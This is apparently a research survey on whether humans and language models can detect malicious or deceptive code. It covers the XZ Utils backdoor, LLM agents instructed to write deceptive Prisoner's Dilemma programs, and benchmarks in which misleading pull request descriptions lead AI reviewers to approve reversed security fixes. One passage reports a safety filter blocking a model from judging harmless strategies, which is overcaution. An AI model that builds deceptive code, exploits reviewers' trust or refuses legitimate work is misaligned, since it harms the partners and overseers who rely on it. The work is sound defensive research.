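Reviewers can reasonably consider who the code's author is when they are looking for honest mistakes. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 changes that introduced vulnerabilities. Changes by less experienced contributors were between 1.8 and 24 times more likely to be vulnerable. But a good record shows competence, which a dishonest author may also have, and such an author can build up a record of honest work to gain trust later.

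### XZ Utils

Someone did this to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools widely used on Linux. According to Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, nearly 30,000 packages in the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux depend on it directly or indirectly. Yet the project relied mainly on one volunteer, Lasse Collin.

In late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending small, legitimate improvements. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) describes how Collin came under sustained social pressure during the same period, while Jia Tan became a co-maintainer with the right to change the code directly. In June 2023 another newcomer supplied a feature that the backdoor later used. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) notes that this contribution might have been genuine, although its author did nothing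 more on the project after the attack became public.

The first part of the backdoor entered the project on 22 January 2024. Jia Tan had hidden it in files that appeared to be test data, with a note that discouraged people from examining them closely. Small changes to the build instructions put it into the finished program. The backdoor interfered with OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, so that the attacker could run commands without a valid login.

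A careful reviewer would have had trouble with those files anyway. When someone changes source code, the reviewing software displays the old and new lines. Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* that a change to a binary file, which stores data in a form meant for machines, produces no comparison that a person can read. Compression tools also have an obvious reason to keep such files for testing.

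The compromised version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February. In early March the backdoor caused problems with Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors while a program runs, but version 5.6.1, released on 9 March, still contained the backdoor. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that performance anomalies eventually revealed it. Debian returned to an older version on 28 March, 66 days after the first malicious change.

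The program's behaviour led to the backdoor's discovery. Reading code still played a part in the investigation, but code review had not stopped the backdoor before release. Review may have had little chance to stop it, since Jia Tan could make changes without another person's approval. The case is therefore better evidence about how attackers avoid review than about how well reviewers read. An AI system might have helped at a later stage. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 labelled the compiled library malicious when researchers gave it the differences from an earlier version.

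The attack made some organisations more suspicious of everyone. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) describes a 2025 meeting of software companies where one participant reported treating every change as possibly malicious, and others agreed. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants in a government meeting later that year still wanted to know who had written their software and how far they could trust those people. Reviewers can do both if they use an author's record to estimate competence but still read the code.

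### PHP, vsFTPd and ProFTPD

Other attackers have planted backdoors without years of preparation. In 2021 someone broke into the server that held the source code of PHP, a language many websites use, and added code that would have let an attacker run commands on a website's server. The PHP project found the changes before any official release included them.

In 2010 and 2011, attackers broke into the servers that distributed vsFTPd and ProFTPD, two file-transfer programs, and replaced official releases with backdoored versions. The vsFTPd version gave full control of the computer to anyone who logged in with a certain user name. People downloaded the altered releases for several days. A reviewer who had read every line in the projects' source code repositories could have missed both backdoors, because the attackers had changed only the packages that users received.

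Kokkonis and colleagues, who propose automated tests to catch such backdoors, attribute the discovery of these incidents to "a combination of manual inspection and chance". Human reading therefore helped, but the incidents don't show how often it works.

### Why incidents do not give a detection rate

Calculating a detection rate requires a count of all the bad programs, including those nobody has found. People eventually caught 100% of the backdoors if attackers planted only these four, but only 10% if attackers planted 40 and the other 36 are still hidden, and the public record would look the same in either case.

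The four known cases may also be unrepresentative of undiscovered ones, and so make hidden code look easier to find than it is. The XZ Utils backdoor drew attention because it affected performance, and a better-made one might have gone unnoticed.

The record is also biased in the other direction. A maintainer may reject a suspicious change as badly written without realising that it was an attack, and so never report it. Ordinary review might therefore stop more attacks than the famous cases suggest. The record leaves out honest work that reviewers wrongly rejected too, so it cannot provide a false alarm rate.

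Discovering the XZ backdoor after 66 days still reduced the harm to people who would have used the software for years. But two agents that meet for a single deal need to find the problem before they act, so a discovery two months later would count as a miss.

### The University of Minnesota patches

Researchers who submit the bad code themselves know how much of it there is to find. A team at the University of Minnesota tried this with the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to see whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software unnoticed. The team submitted "hypocrite commits", its name for changes that deliberately introduced serious bugs. The kernel's reviewers did not know they were taking part in research.

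This made the test more realistic than the online experiments, whose participants at least knew that someone was studying their reviews. It was also a test of feasibility, and one flawed patch that passes review is enough to show that the attack is possible. Estimating a detection rate would take many flawed patches, along with enough honest ones to measure false alarms.

Each of those patches would also take up a maintainer's time. *Automatic Detecting Unethical Behavior in Open-source Software Projects* (2023) recounts that the Linux developers objected that the experiment was "not ethical" and had wasted the time of people reviewing invalid patches. The argument for deceiving reviewers is that a warning changes how they review, which experiments by Braz and colleagues confirm. But the reviewers had not agreed to take part, and a larger study with more reliable numbers would have imposed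 on them even more.

The kernel's leaders responded in 2021 by banning contributions from all University of Minnesota email addresses. They also decided to undo every patch the university had previously submitted, according to *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026). That decision covered people who had nothing to do with the experiment. After learning that some of the university's patches were dishonest, the maintainers no longer trusted their earlier approval of the others.

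The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board has since published guidelines for researchers, under which kernel developers consent to receive only contributions made in good faith. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) is an example of what this permits. It reports how the developers responded when they were sent real fixes for 32 problems. A new test with flawed patches would need the project's permission, perhaps from leaders who could agree without telling individual reviewers when to expect the patches.

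## Language models reading strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma

Human code reviewers mostly look for mistakes and attacks, while an agent in an open-source game has the narrower task of predicting whether the other agent's program will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested twelve language models on a version of this task in a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Their study is still the most direct test of this ability, although nobody had hidden anything in the programs.

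Before language models, programs were bad at analysing each other's code. Glass recounts a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which every entry received its opponent's source code. Attempts to analyse that code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random. An entry could only apply rules its author had written in advance, whereas a language model can at least try to understand a program nobody anticipated.

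### How the SPARC benchmark works

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test, SPARC (Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation), uses the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play several rounds and can react to each other's earlier moves.

The programs come from the Axelrod library, a public collection of strategies for this game, written in Python. It is named after Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who ran early computer tournaments of the game. The researchers used 239 strategies, which range from 23 to 278 lines and average 76. Of these, 154 always make the same move in the same situation, and the other 85 make some choices at random.

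To determine the correct answers, the researchers ran each strategy for ten rounds against a program that always cooperates. A strategy counted as cooperative only if it cooperated in all ten rounds. Each model then received the strategy's code and predicted, yes or no, whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds.

Tit-for-Tat, one of the best-known strategies, is short enough to trace by hand. The program cooperates if the opponent has not yet moved, and otherwise repeats the opponent's last move.

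| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-Tat's moves | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Opponent that defects only in round 3 | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| Tit-for-Tat's moves | C | C | C | D | C | C |

The unconditional cooperator never defects, so Tit-for-Tat has no defection to copy. It cooperates ten times, and the right answer is yes. Against the second opponent, Tit-for-Tat retaliates in round 4 and cooperates again in round 5. SPARC includes only the match against the unconditional cooperator.

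The labels are crude. Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, gets the same label as a program that always defects, even though it cooperates with the unconditional cooperator in nine rounds out of ten. A program that waited until round 11 to defect would count as cooperative.

### Results with and without meaningful names

If a program contains the name "Tit-for-Tat", a model may rely on what it learned about the strategy in training instead of reading the code. The researchers therefore tested three versions of each program. The first was the original, and the second, the masked version, had all comments and documentation removed and the strategies given uninformative names. In the third, a software tool also replaced all names, including those of functions and variables, with random strings, though traces of the strategy's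 original name survived in about 2% of programs.

| Model | Original code | Masked code | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |

These figures are accuracies. The first four models were told to reason step by step before answering. The last two are reasoning models, which do this without being told.

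OpenAI's o4-mini did best on all three versions. It misjudged about 30 of the 239 original programs and about 38 when all names were replaced. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the effect of replacing names as minor, which is true for the strongest models. But some smaller models lost much more, including GPT-4.1 Nano, which fell by 13 points, and Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest model tested, which fell by almost 10. These two had probably been relying partly on names.

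Step-by-step reasoning affected accuracy more than names did. Mistral Small got 40.2% of the original programs right when it had to answer with one word, and 79.7% when it could write out its reasoning first. GPT-4.1 improved from 78.4% to 85.1%. Reasoning probably helps because a reader has to keep track of what the program remembers from one round to the next, and a one-word answer leaves no room to do so.

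### Strategies that use chance

The models were significantly less accurate on the 85 strategies that make random choices. Part of the reason may lie in the answer key. Suppose a strategy has a 10% chance of defecting in each round. Its chance of cooperating in all ten rounds is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so the best prediction is that it will defect at some point. But the paper describes a single ten-round match for each strategy, and in about a third of such matches the strategy would happen to cooperate throughout and get the label "cooperative". A reader that understood the program perfectly would then lose a point. If the chance of defecting were 1% per round, the same reader would predict cooperation and be wrong about one time in ten.

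Some errors on random programs are therefore due to chance, so no model could reliably score 100%. An estimate of how often a program defects would also be more useful than a yes or no to an agent deciding whether to deal with it.

### What an accuracy of 88% can hide

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report how many of the 239 strategies counted as cooperative, so nobody can tell how much better o4-mini did than a reader that always gives the same answer.

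The possible range of detection and false alarm rates is wide. The table below shows the extreme cases consistent with o4-mini's roughly 30 errors on the original code, for four hypothetical shares of cooperative strategies. A "defector" is any strategy that defects at least once in the ten rounds.

| Share of strategies that are cooperative | Accuracy from always giving the more common answer | Lowest possible detection rate | Highest possible false alarm rate |
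|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 79% | 31% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 21% |
| 80% | 80% | 38% | 16% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% | 14% |

If 90% of the strategies were cooperative, o4-mini would have done slightly worse than a reader that called every strategy cooperative, and it might have caught no defectors. If 60% were cooperative, it must have caught at least 69% of the defectors.

Mistral Small's score of 40.2% is a clue to which row is closest. Guessing by coin flip on the 239 programs would produce a score that low less than once in 500 attempts, so the model probably favoured one answer that was usually wrong. If it always gave that answer, the other answer was right for about 60% of the programs, and o4-mini was clearly reading the code rather than guessing the more common label. This is only an inference, and it doesn't show which kind of error o4-mini made.

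### Code with nothing to hide

People contributed strategies to the Axelrod library so that others could study and use them. They had no reason to make a strategy look more cooperative than it was, and they did not know that a language model would later judge it.

Replacing names with random strings removes true hints from such a program without adding false ones. A dishonest author would use misleading names or write a false comment. The researchers also told the models that the names in these programs were meaningless and that they should concentrate on the structure, a warning that a victim of hidden defection doesn't get. o4-mini lost 3.4 points when it had no helpful names, and it could lose much more by believing misleading ones.

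The strategies may also have been familiar to the models. People have written about Tit-for-Tat and similar strategies for decades, the library is public, and a program's structure stays recognisable when its names change. In Braz and colleagues' study, human reviewers noticed a textbook attack about three times as often as an unfamiliar flaw, and language models could have a similar advantage with textbook strategies.

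Even a correct prediction of a program's SPARC label doesn't show how the program responds to defection, which an agent also needs to know. SPARC gives Tit-for-Tat and the unconditional cooperator the same label because both cooperate with someone who always cooperates. But an opponent could exploit the unconditional cooperator forever, and Tit-for-Tat for only one round. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner reasonably argue that an agent can reciprocate if it can tell whether the other program is conditionally cooperative, but SPARC doesn't test whether models can tell.

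The label can make a program seem safer or more dangerous to an agent than it is. A program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and defects against everyone else would not be labeled a defector. In Glass's tournament, a strategy called "Cooperation coalition" does roughly the opposite. It takes everything from partners who share unconditionally, on the grounds that they make life easy for cheats, but shares with more selective partners. An equivalent Prisoner's Dilemma program would be labeled a defector, although a selective partner could safely deal with it.

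SPARC's programs also react only to past moves and don't read their opponents' code. In an open-source game, a program may behave differently depending on who is inspecting it.

### Agents with instructions to deceive

In their second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write the programs. All the agents used Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The researchers did ten runs of ten stages each. At every stage, each agent wrote a plan in ordinary language and turned it into a Python program, and the two programs then played against each other. From the second stage onwards, an agent could read its opponent's previous program and the record of earlier results before writing its next program, but it never saw its opponent's plan.

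Each agent had one of three sets of instructions. Payoff maximisers were told only to get the highest score they could. Cooperative agents had the same aim but were told not to deceive or harm the opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped them.

They played the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, with ten rounds at each stage, and the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a small grid and collect coins. A player gets one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Cooperating therefore means leaving the other player's coins alone.

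GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged what each program was trying to do. The categories included defending against the opponent's last program, trying to exploit it, and feinting, which meant that the program seemed designed mainly to mislead. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints with any frequency. The paper charts these rates but doesn't give the numbers.

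The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game. Agents of every type generally did best when paired with a cooperative agent, and both the deceptive agents and the payoff maximisers took moderate advantage of cooperative ones. The payoff maximisers were the strongest in the Coin Game, even though nobody had suggested deception to them.

One explanation is that the agents saw through the deception, but the experiment didn't test this. GPT-4o judged whether each program was meant to mislead, but nobody recorded whether the opponent was fooled. GPT-4o could read the agent's private plan as well as its code, so it could have learned about a trick that it might have missed in the code alone, or counted a program as deceptive when its code hid very little.

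The one deceptive program that the paper prints in full, from the Coin Game, suggests that the second problem was real. The agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and to use a decoy routine and false comments to disguise the program as a much simpler one. The finished program predicts the opponent's move, but it has no decoy or comments, and a reader can follow the prediction line by line. The instructions for turning plans into code forbade comments, so the agents couldn't use one of the most obvious ways to lie about a program.

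So the modest gains may mean that Kimi K2 was not very good at hiding defection, or that the setup gave it few chances to. Newer models write much better code, so the result is weak evidence about how well they would deceive.

### Why the programs stopped reading

Between stages, the language model read the opponent's previous program. During the game, the agent's program received the opponent's current source code as text and could search it or break it into parts, but without help from a language model.

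The researchers measured this second kind of reading by tracing the opponent's code through each program and checking whether it affected any decisions. Programs used the opponent's code during the game most at the first stage, when the agents had no earlier program to study, and much less after that. The agents had shifted to adapting between games, since GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of programs from the later stages to be unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

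In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler as agents settled on variations of Tit-for-Tat, which are hard to exploit. Programs for the Coin Game mostly became more complex, because planning around moving players and new coins takes more work.

Deceivers may also have gained so little because programs moved away from reading their opponents' code. A program that responds only to moves can't be fooled by misleading code. If Tit-for-Tat meets an unexpected defection, it gets 0 instead of 3 in that round and defects in the next. This protection depends on having a next round. Two agents that meet once, for a single large deal, have no earlier moves to respond to and can only judge each other by their code.

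An additional experiment did make programs rely on reading each other's code. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code is similar to their own, a looser version of Tennenholtz's exact-copy rule. Two agents wrote their programs independently, and the programs inspected each other with simple tools such as keyword searches. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

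Honest programs can evidently recognise each other without being identical. But no match included a program that imitated a cooperator to cheat. A keyword search would be a weak defence against such a program, because the right words can appear in code that does nothing.

### Deceivers in a population

A strategy that gains little in one match can still spread if it does slightly better than the alternatives over time. To see which type of agent would survive, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory. They calculated the average payoff of each type against each other type, started with equal numbers of all three, and let successful types grow at the expense of the rest:

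growth of a type = its share of the population × (its average payoff − the average payoff of the whole population)

A type that makes up a third of the population and earns 3 when the average is 2.5 would grow at a rate of about 0.17. The payoffs change as the shares change, because agents meet different opponents.

In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers replaced all cooperative and deceptive agents, whatever the starting mix. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents. The starting mix determines which one the population reaches, so either type can persist once it is common enough.

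The model uses fixed payoffs between types, so it leaves out the possibility that agents get better at deceiving or noticing deception. It also groups agents by their instructions, so a population of "deceptive" agents contains many programs that are ordinary variations of Tit-for-Tat.

Duclaux and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern when they ran the same kind of population model with programs that act on mathematical proofs about each other. The more the programs could learn about their opponents, the more cooperation survived. Those programs cannot be misled, because a proof in their system is always correct, unlike a language model's reading.

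A code reader is also less useful when few programs in a population are deceptive, because most of its alarms are then false. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested newer models in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. If deployed agents are similar, a code reader would mostly be inspecting honest programs.

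### Answering code with code

At about the same time, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs in response to other programs. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, they credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with being the first to use language models as approximate interpreters of each other's code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues focus on training groups of AI agents. Such agents are usually neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret, so they propose writing each agent's behaviour as readable code instead.

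In their method, one agent's program stays fixed while o4-mini reads it and writes a reply. The reply then runs against the fixed program. The model receives any error messages and a record of the game to help it improve its code. After several revisions, the agents swap roles.

The agents always share the same interests. In one test game, each agent gets 11 points if both choose the best option, but each loses 30 if one of them picks the second-best instead. A player who can't see the other's program might avoid the best option as too risky. When they could read each other's code, the agents quickly reached the best result in this game and in two similar ones. They were much less consistent in a harder task where two agents must find each other on a grid and pick up food together.

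Lin and colleagues say that sharing full source code is justified when agents have no incentive to deceive each other, as in these tasks. Their method would partly make up for misreading the code, because the model sees how its program performed and can try again. The results are therefore good evidence that readable code helps willing partners coordinate, but they don't show how often o4-mini understood the code the first time.

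Reading a program's code can also help a model write an opponent to beat it. In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether models can reconstruct a hidden program by watching it play. To check whether the reconstructions were useful, they had five models write programs to beat 20 fixed opponents in four competitive games. The models worked with the rules alone, with a reconstruction of the opponent's program, or with the opponent's real source code.

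All five models won most often with the real code and least often with only the rules. The code helped most where a model had been doing badly without information. The opponents were realistic programs that other language models had written for competitions, so the result is some evidence that models can put unfamiliar strategic code to practical use. However, the models had several rounds to improve, as in the work by Lin and colleagues. The researchers also note that the opponents don't try to conceal their strategies.

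The result suggests that showing one's code is risky, because a partner who can read it well enough to trust it can also look for weaknesses in it. An owner with an honest but badly written program might do worse by revealing it than by refusing to deal.

### Newer models and strategies in plain language

The models in SPARC are much less capable than those of late 2026, and none of these later studies repeated the test. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes on the same programs, except those whose label depended on chance. The closest recent evidence comes from Glass, who tested newer models on strategies written in plain English instead of code.

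Each of nine strategies sets out when its owner would share a sum of money with another player and when they would keep it all. A language model reads two strategies and decides what the first strategy's owner would do when paired with the second's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 decided all 81 pairings, including each strategy with itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the same decisions in 79 pairings and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 78. The disagreements involved fine distinctions, such as whether a strategy is lenient enough towards cheats to deserve punishment.

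None of the strategies that adapt to their partner shared with the one openly selfish strategy. This was an easy case because the selfish strategy's entire text is a statement that it always takes the money.

High agreement doesn't mean the models were right. SPARC could check a prediction by running the program, but here the model's decision is itself the outcome. Some pairings don't even have a single right answer. If two players each promise to share only if the other would, it is equally consistent for both to share and for both to take. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing in such a case, partly because it regarded the strategy as cooperative. Glass defends this choice as what the strategy's author most likely intended. But a dishonest author could exploit a reader that fills gaps by assuming good intentions, and Glass acknowledges that deliberately misrepresented strategies would change how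 the game works.

Safety filters meant to prevent cybersecurity misuse blocked Claude Fable 5 from judging eight pairings, all involving the same harmless strategy, so an older model judged them instead. An agent that treats a refusal to answer as a warning would have rejected an honest partner.

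## Pull requests with false justifications

The strategies in SPARC came with little explanation, and the researchers removed even that for part of the test. A dishonest agent could send its program with a reassuring description of what it does. Code review is a good setting for measuring the effect of such descriptions, because pull requests usually include them. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI reviewers approve a harmful change when the description misrepresents it. The code flaws it used came from real projects, and nearly all of the deception is in the accompanying text.

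### Security fixes in reverse

The researchers started with 150 public records of vulnerabilities in open-source projects, each linked to the change that fixed it. They took each project as it stood after the fix and reversed the fix, which restored the original flaw. The flaws belong to the top ten types on a 2025 list of dangerous software weaknesses from MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation.

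In one example, a program passed its input to the operating system as separate pieces of data, so nothing in the input could act as a command. The pull request undid this fix by joining everything into a single line of text, where an attacker could insert commands. Its description presented the change as routine code cleanup.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the titles and descriptions. Each of the 150 changes appeared under 15 kinds of misleading description, making 2,250 pull requests. Melo and colleagues sort the descriptions into four groups.

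| What the description relies on | Examples of the claim |
|---|---|
| The change itself | It only reorganises the code, or it has passed the automated tests |
| The rest of the project | Another part of the program already makes this check, or the change fixes a bug that users reported |
| Evidence from outside | The team has already approved the idea, an expert found it safe, or other software requires it |
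| The reviewer's attention or feelings | The change is urgent, highly technical, or one of many harmless edits |

Each review agent was a language model that could read the changed lines, open other files in the project and search the code. The researchers had condensed the project's history so that the agent couldn't find the original fix there. They asked the agent to review the pull request and approve or reject it, but didn't mention security. Human reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study did much worse without a security instruction, so leaving it out probably makes the task harder.

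### Results on the hard cases

Melo and colleagues first filtered the 2,250 pull requests to save money and focus on difficult changes. They ran two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, on all of them, dropped the 1,188 that both rejected, and kept the 1,062 that at least one approved. They then scored eight agents, including these two, on the hard cases that remained.

| Model | Share of harmful pull requests rejected |
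|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% |
| GLM-5 | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (helped select the cases) | 53% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52% |
| Grok Code Fast | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (helped select the cases) | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.7 approved only about 25 of the 1,062 changes, while Kimi K2.5 approved about half. Working longer didn't necessarily help. DeepSeek V4-Flash exchanged nearly twice as many messages with its tools as Kimi K2.5 but did only about as well.

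Haiku's and Nano's scores are misleadingly low because a change counted as hard only if one of them had approved it. On the hard cases involving SQL injection, Haiku rejected 85% and Nano rejected 15%. These rates add up to 100%, which suggests that most of those cases were included because Nano approved them, and the same approvals then lowered Nano's score. If both models' verdicts stayed the same, adding back the 1,188 easy cases would raise Haiku's overall rejection rate to about 78% and Nano's to about 70%.

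The other six models took no part in the selection, so the comparison between them is fairer. If anything, the selection put the two leaders at a disadvantage, because it kept changes that had fooled a smaller model from Anthropic or OpenAI, and models from the same company may have similar blind spots. But none of these percentages shows how often a model would reject misleading pull requests in general, since the researchers had removed more than half of them for being too easy.

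### Rejecting a change for the right reason

A reviewer can reject a harmful change because of its formatting. Melo and colleagues therefore used a second measure, the share of harmful pull requests that an agent rejected mainly for security reasons. On this measure, the agents did much worse on memory errors than on injection flaws, in which an attacker's text runs as a command or code.

| Type of flaw | Claude Opus 4.7: rejected / for security | GPT-5.5: rejected / for security | Kimi K2.5: rejected / for security |
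|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 100% / 94% | 100% / 92% | 68% / 55% |
| Code injection | 99% / 85% | 97% / 79% | 59% / 42% |
| Operating-system command injection | 93% / 81% | 92% / 72% | 47% / 37% |
| Writing outside the assigned memory | 100% / 59% | 100% / 72% | 44% / 22% |
| Reading outside the assigned memory | 97% / 45% | 99% / 57% | 64% / 26% |
| Using memory after releasing it | 96% / 30% | 93% / 20% | 34% / 7% |

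In the last row, GPT-5.5 rejected 93% of the changes that made a program use memory it had already released, but it gave security as the main reason for only 20%. It may still have noticed the flaw in the rest. The same error can crash a program, and a reviewer who objected to the crash would have understood the code without calling it a security problem. But GPT-5.5 could also have rejected a change for lacking tests, and the published rates don't distinguish between these two reasons.

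The second measure is also less strict than the main text of *SEVRA-BENCH* suggests. The text describes a judge that gives credit only when the agent identifies the underlying exploit, but according to an appendix, each model judged in a separate session whether its own explanations were primarily about security. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how generously they graded themselves. The figures for Haiku and Nano also seem to cover a different set of pull requests. Nano reportedly rejected 48% of the SQL injections for security reasons but only 15% for any reason, which is impossible if both figures describe the same cases.

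Rejecting a program for the wrong reason matters most if the agent explains its decision and lets the author resubmit. A dishonest author could then fix the problem the agent named and leave the real flaw in place.

### Claims that a reader can check

The main finding of *SEVRA-BENCH* is that agents often catch false claims in a pull request's description when they can check them against the code change, but false claims that rely on outside evidence mislead the weaker models.

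Suppose the seller from the earlier example attaches two notes to the program that holds the buyer's deposit. One note says the program compares both times on the same clock, which the buyer can check by reading the code. The other says a law firm has approved the program. The buyer can't confirm or refute this from the code, and the program will treat the deposit the same way whether or not the law firm exists. A careful buyer would check the first claim and give the second no weight in predicting what the program does.

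A reviewer can check a claim about the rest of a project, but only by looking outside the change itself. For example, if the author of a change removes a safety check because "another file already does this", the reviewer has to look for the other file to find out whether that is true.

The following table shows how often five models rejected harmful changes for security reasons, averaged over the descriptions in each group. It leaves out the two small models that helped select the cases and Grok Code Fast, which rarely gave security reasons.

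| What the description relies on | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change itself | 71% | 67% | 65% | 40% | 41% |
| The rest of the project | 75% | 69% | 68% | 36% | 34% |
| Evidence from outside | 77% | 71% | 63% | 32% | 29% |
| The reviewer's attention or feelings | 70% | 61% | 66% | 32% | 33% |

DeepSeek V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5 did noticeably worse when the claim rested on outside evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did slightly better, so they apparently did not rely on the author's word.

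One kind of description accounts for much of the gap. When the author claimed that the team had already approved the idea, DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 13% of the changes for security reasons and Kimi K2.5 rejected 12%, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 4.7. Without that description, DeepSeek's average for outside evidence rises to 38%, close to its 40% for claims about the change itself. An invented security analysis also counts as outside evidence, but DeepSeek and Kimi resisted it better than most of the checkable claims. Whether a claim can be checked therefore explains some of the pattern, but its subject also matters, perhaps because a description that discusses security reminds the reviewer to think about it.

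GLM-5 rejected a harmful change under one description and approved the same change under another. The first verdict shows that it could find a reason to refuse the code, so an inability to read the code doesn't explain the approval. Each agent reviewed each pull request only once, so a single reversal could be chance, and the averages are better evidence that descriptions change verdicts.

Some of the more dramatic figures in *SEVRA-BENCH* are based on very few cases. *SEVRA-BENCH* reports that DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected every change that cited an outside authority but only 18% of those that claimed prior approval. The published margin of error implies that the 18% is two pull requests out of eleven. Some kinds of description could also come with extra tests or small genuine improvements, so the reviewer may not have seen exactly the same change each time.

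### No measure of false alarms

Both measures in *SEVRA-BENCH* count only harmful changes, so an agent can score well by rejecting everything. Melo and colleagues also collected some harmless pull requests, all straightforward security fixes, but neither measure uses them. The researchers acknowledge that testing on such clear cases may underestimate how often agents reject honest work.

An agent could also tell these harmless changes from the harmful ones without working out whether a check was needed. The harmless changes are security fixes, which usually add a protection, and the harmful ones reverse such fixes, so the agent could reject anything that removes a check. A better test would include honest changes that remove a check because it is redundant.

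Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) show in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* that a test without harmless code can be misleading. They gave eight models 435 flawed pieces of C and C++ code and the 435 repaired versions, and varied only the information that came with the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the flawed pieces when told that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when told that the analysis had marked it safe. It also flagged 32 points more of the repaired pieces. A test with only flawed code would have recorded a large improvement, although the model had only become more willing to flag code.

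When the experiment varied the supposed author, between 49% and 55% of the models' alarms were correct. Flagging code at random would have done about as well, because half of the pieces were flawed. These models saw only an isolated piece of code and had to explain their answer in at most ten words. The agents in *SEVRA-BENCH* could explore the whole project, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 usually gave relevant reasons for rejecting injection flaws, which is some evidence of real skill. But the published results aren't enough to calculate how many honest authors they would have turned away.

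Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, reports a false alarm rate of 0.03% for its detector of malicious pull requests. But it describes a test set of hundreds of pull requests, and with fewer than a thousand harmless changes, a single false alarm would put the rate above 0.1%.

### Public flaws and attackers who get one try

All the flaws in *SEVRA-BENCH* and their fixes were public before the test, so the models may have seen them in training. A model that remembers a fix could recognise the reversed version without working out what is wrong with it. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and say it is a particular concern for large commercial models whose training data is secret. Those models also scored highest. They could not rely on memory in this way when reading code that another agent wrote for a particular deal.

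The two leading models also scored close to the maximum, so the test can't distinguish them well from the stronger models of late 2026. A new model that scored 99% might still be easy to fool with a more convincing false justification.

The attackers in *SEVRA-BENCH* submitted each change once, under a fixed kind of description, and never learned why a reviewer had rejected it. They also had to fit the whole attack into a single pull request. *PRWeaver* (2026) instead studies attacks that span several pull requests, each plausible on its own. A reviewer who considers them one at a time might have no good reason to reject any of them.

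### Telling the reviewer that the code is safe

All 15 descriptions in *SEVRA-BENCH* are dishonest, so the results only compare dishonest descriptions with each other. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review*, Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared reassuring claims with neutral instructions, and also let attackers revise their descriptions.

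The first experiment used 247 files with known vulnerabilities and 250 files with the vulnerabilities repaired. Four models looked for flaws in each file under five sets of instructions: one neutral, two suggesting, weakly or strongly, that the code contained a flaw, and two suggesting that it had none.

| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral | Flawed files flagged, told the code is safe | Repaired files flagged, neutral | Actual flaw found, neutral | Actual flaw found, told the code is safe |
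|---|---|---|---|---|---|
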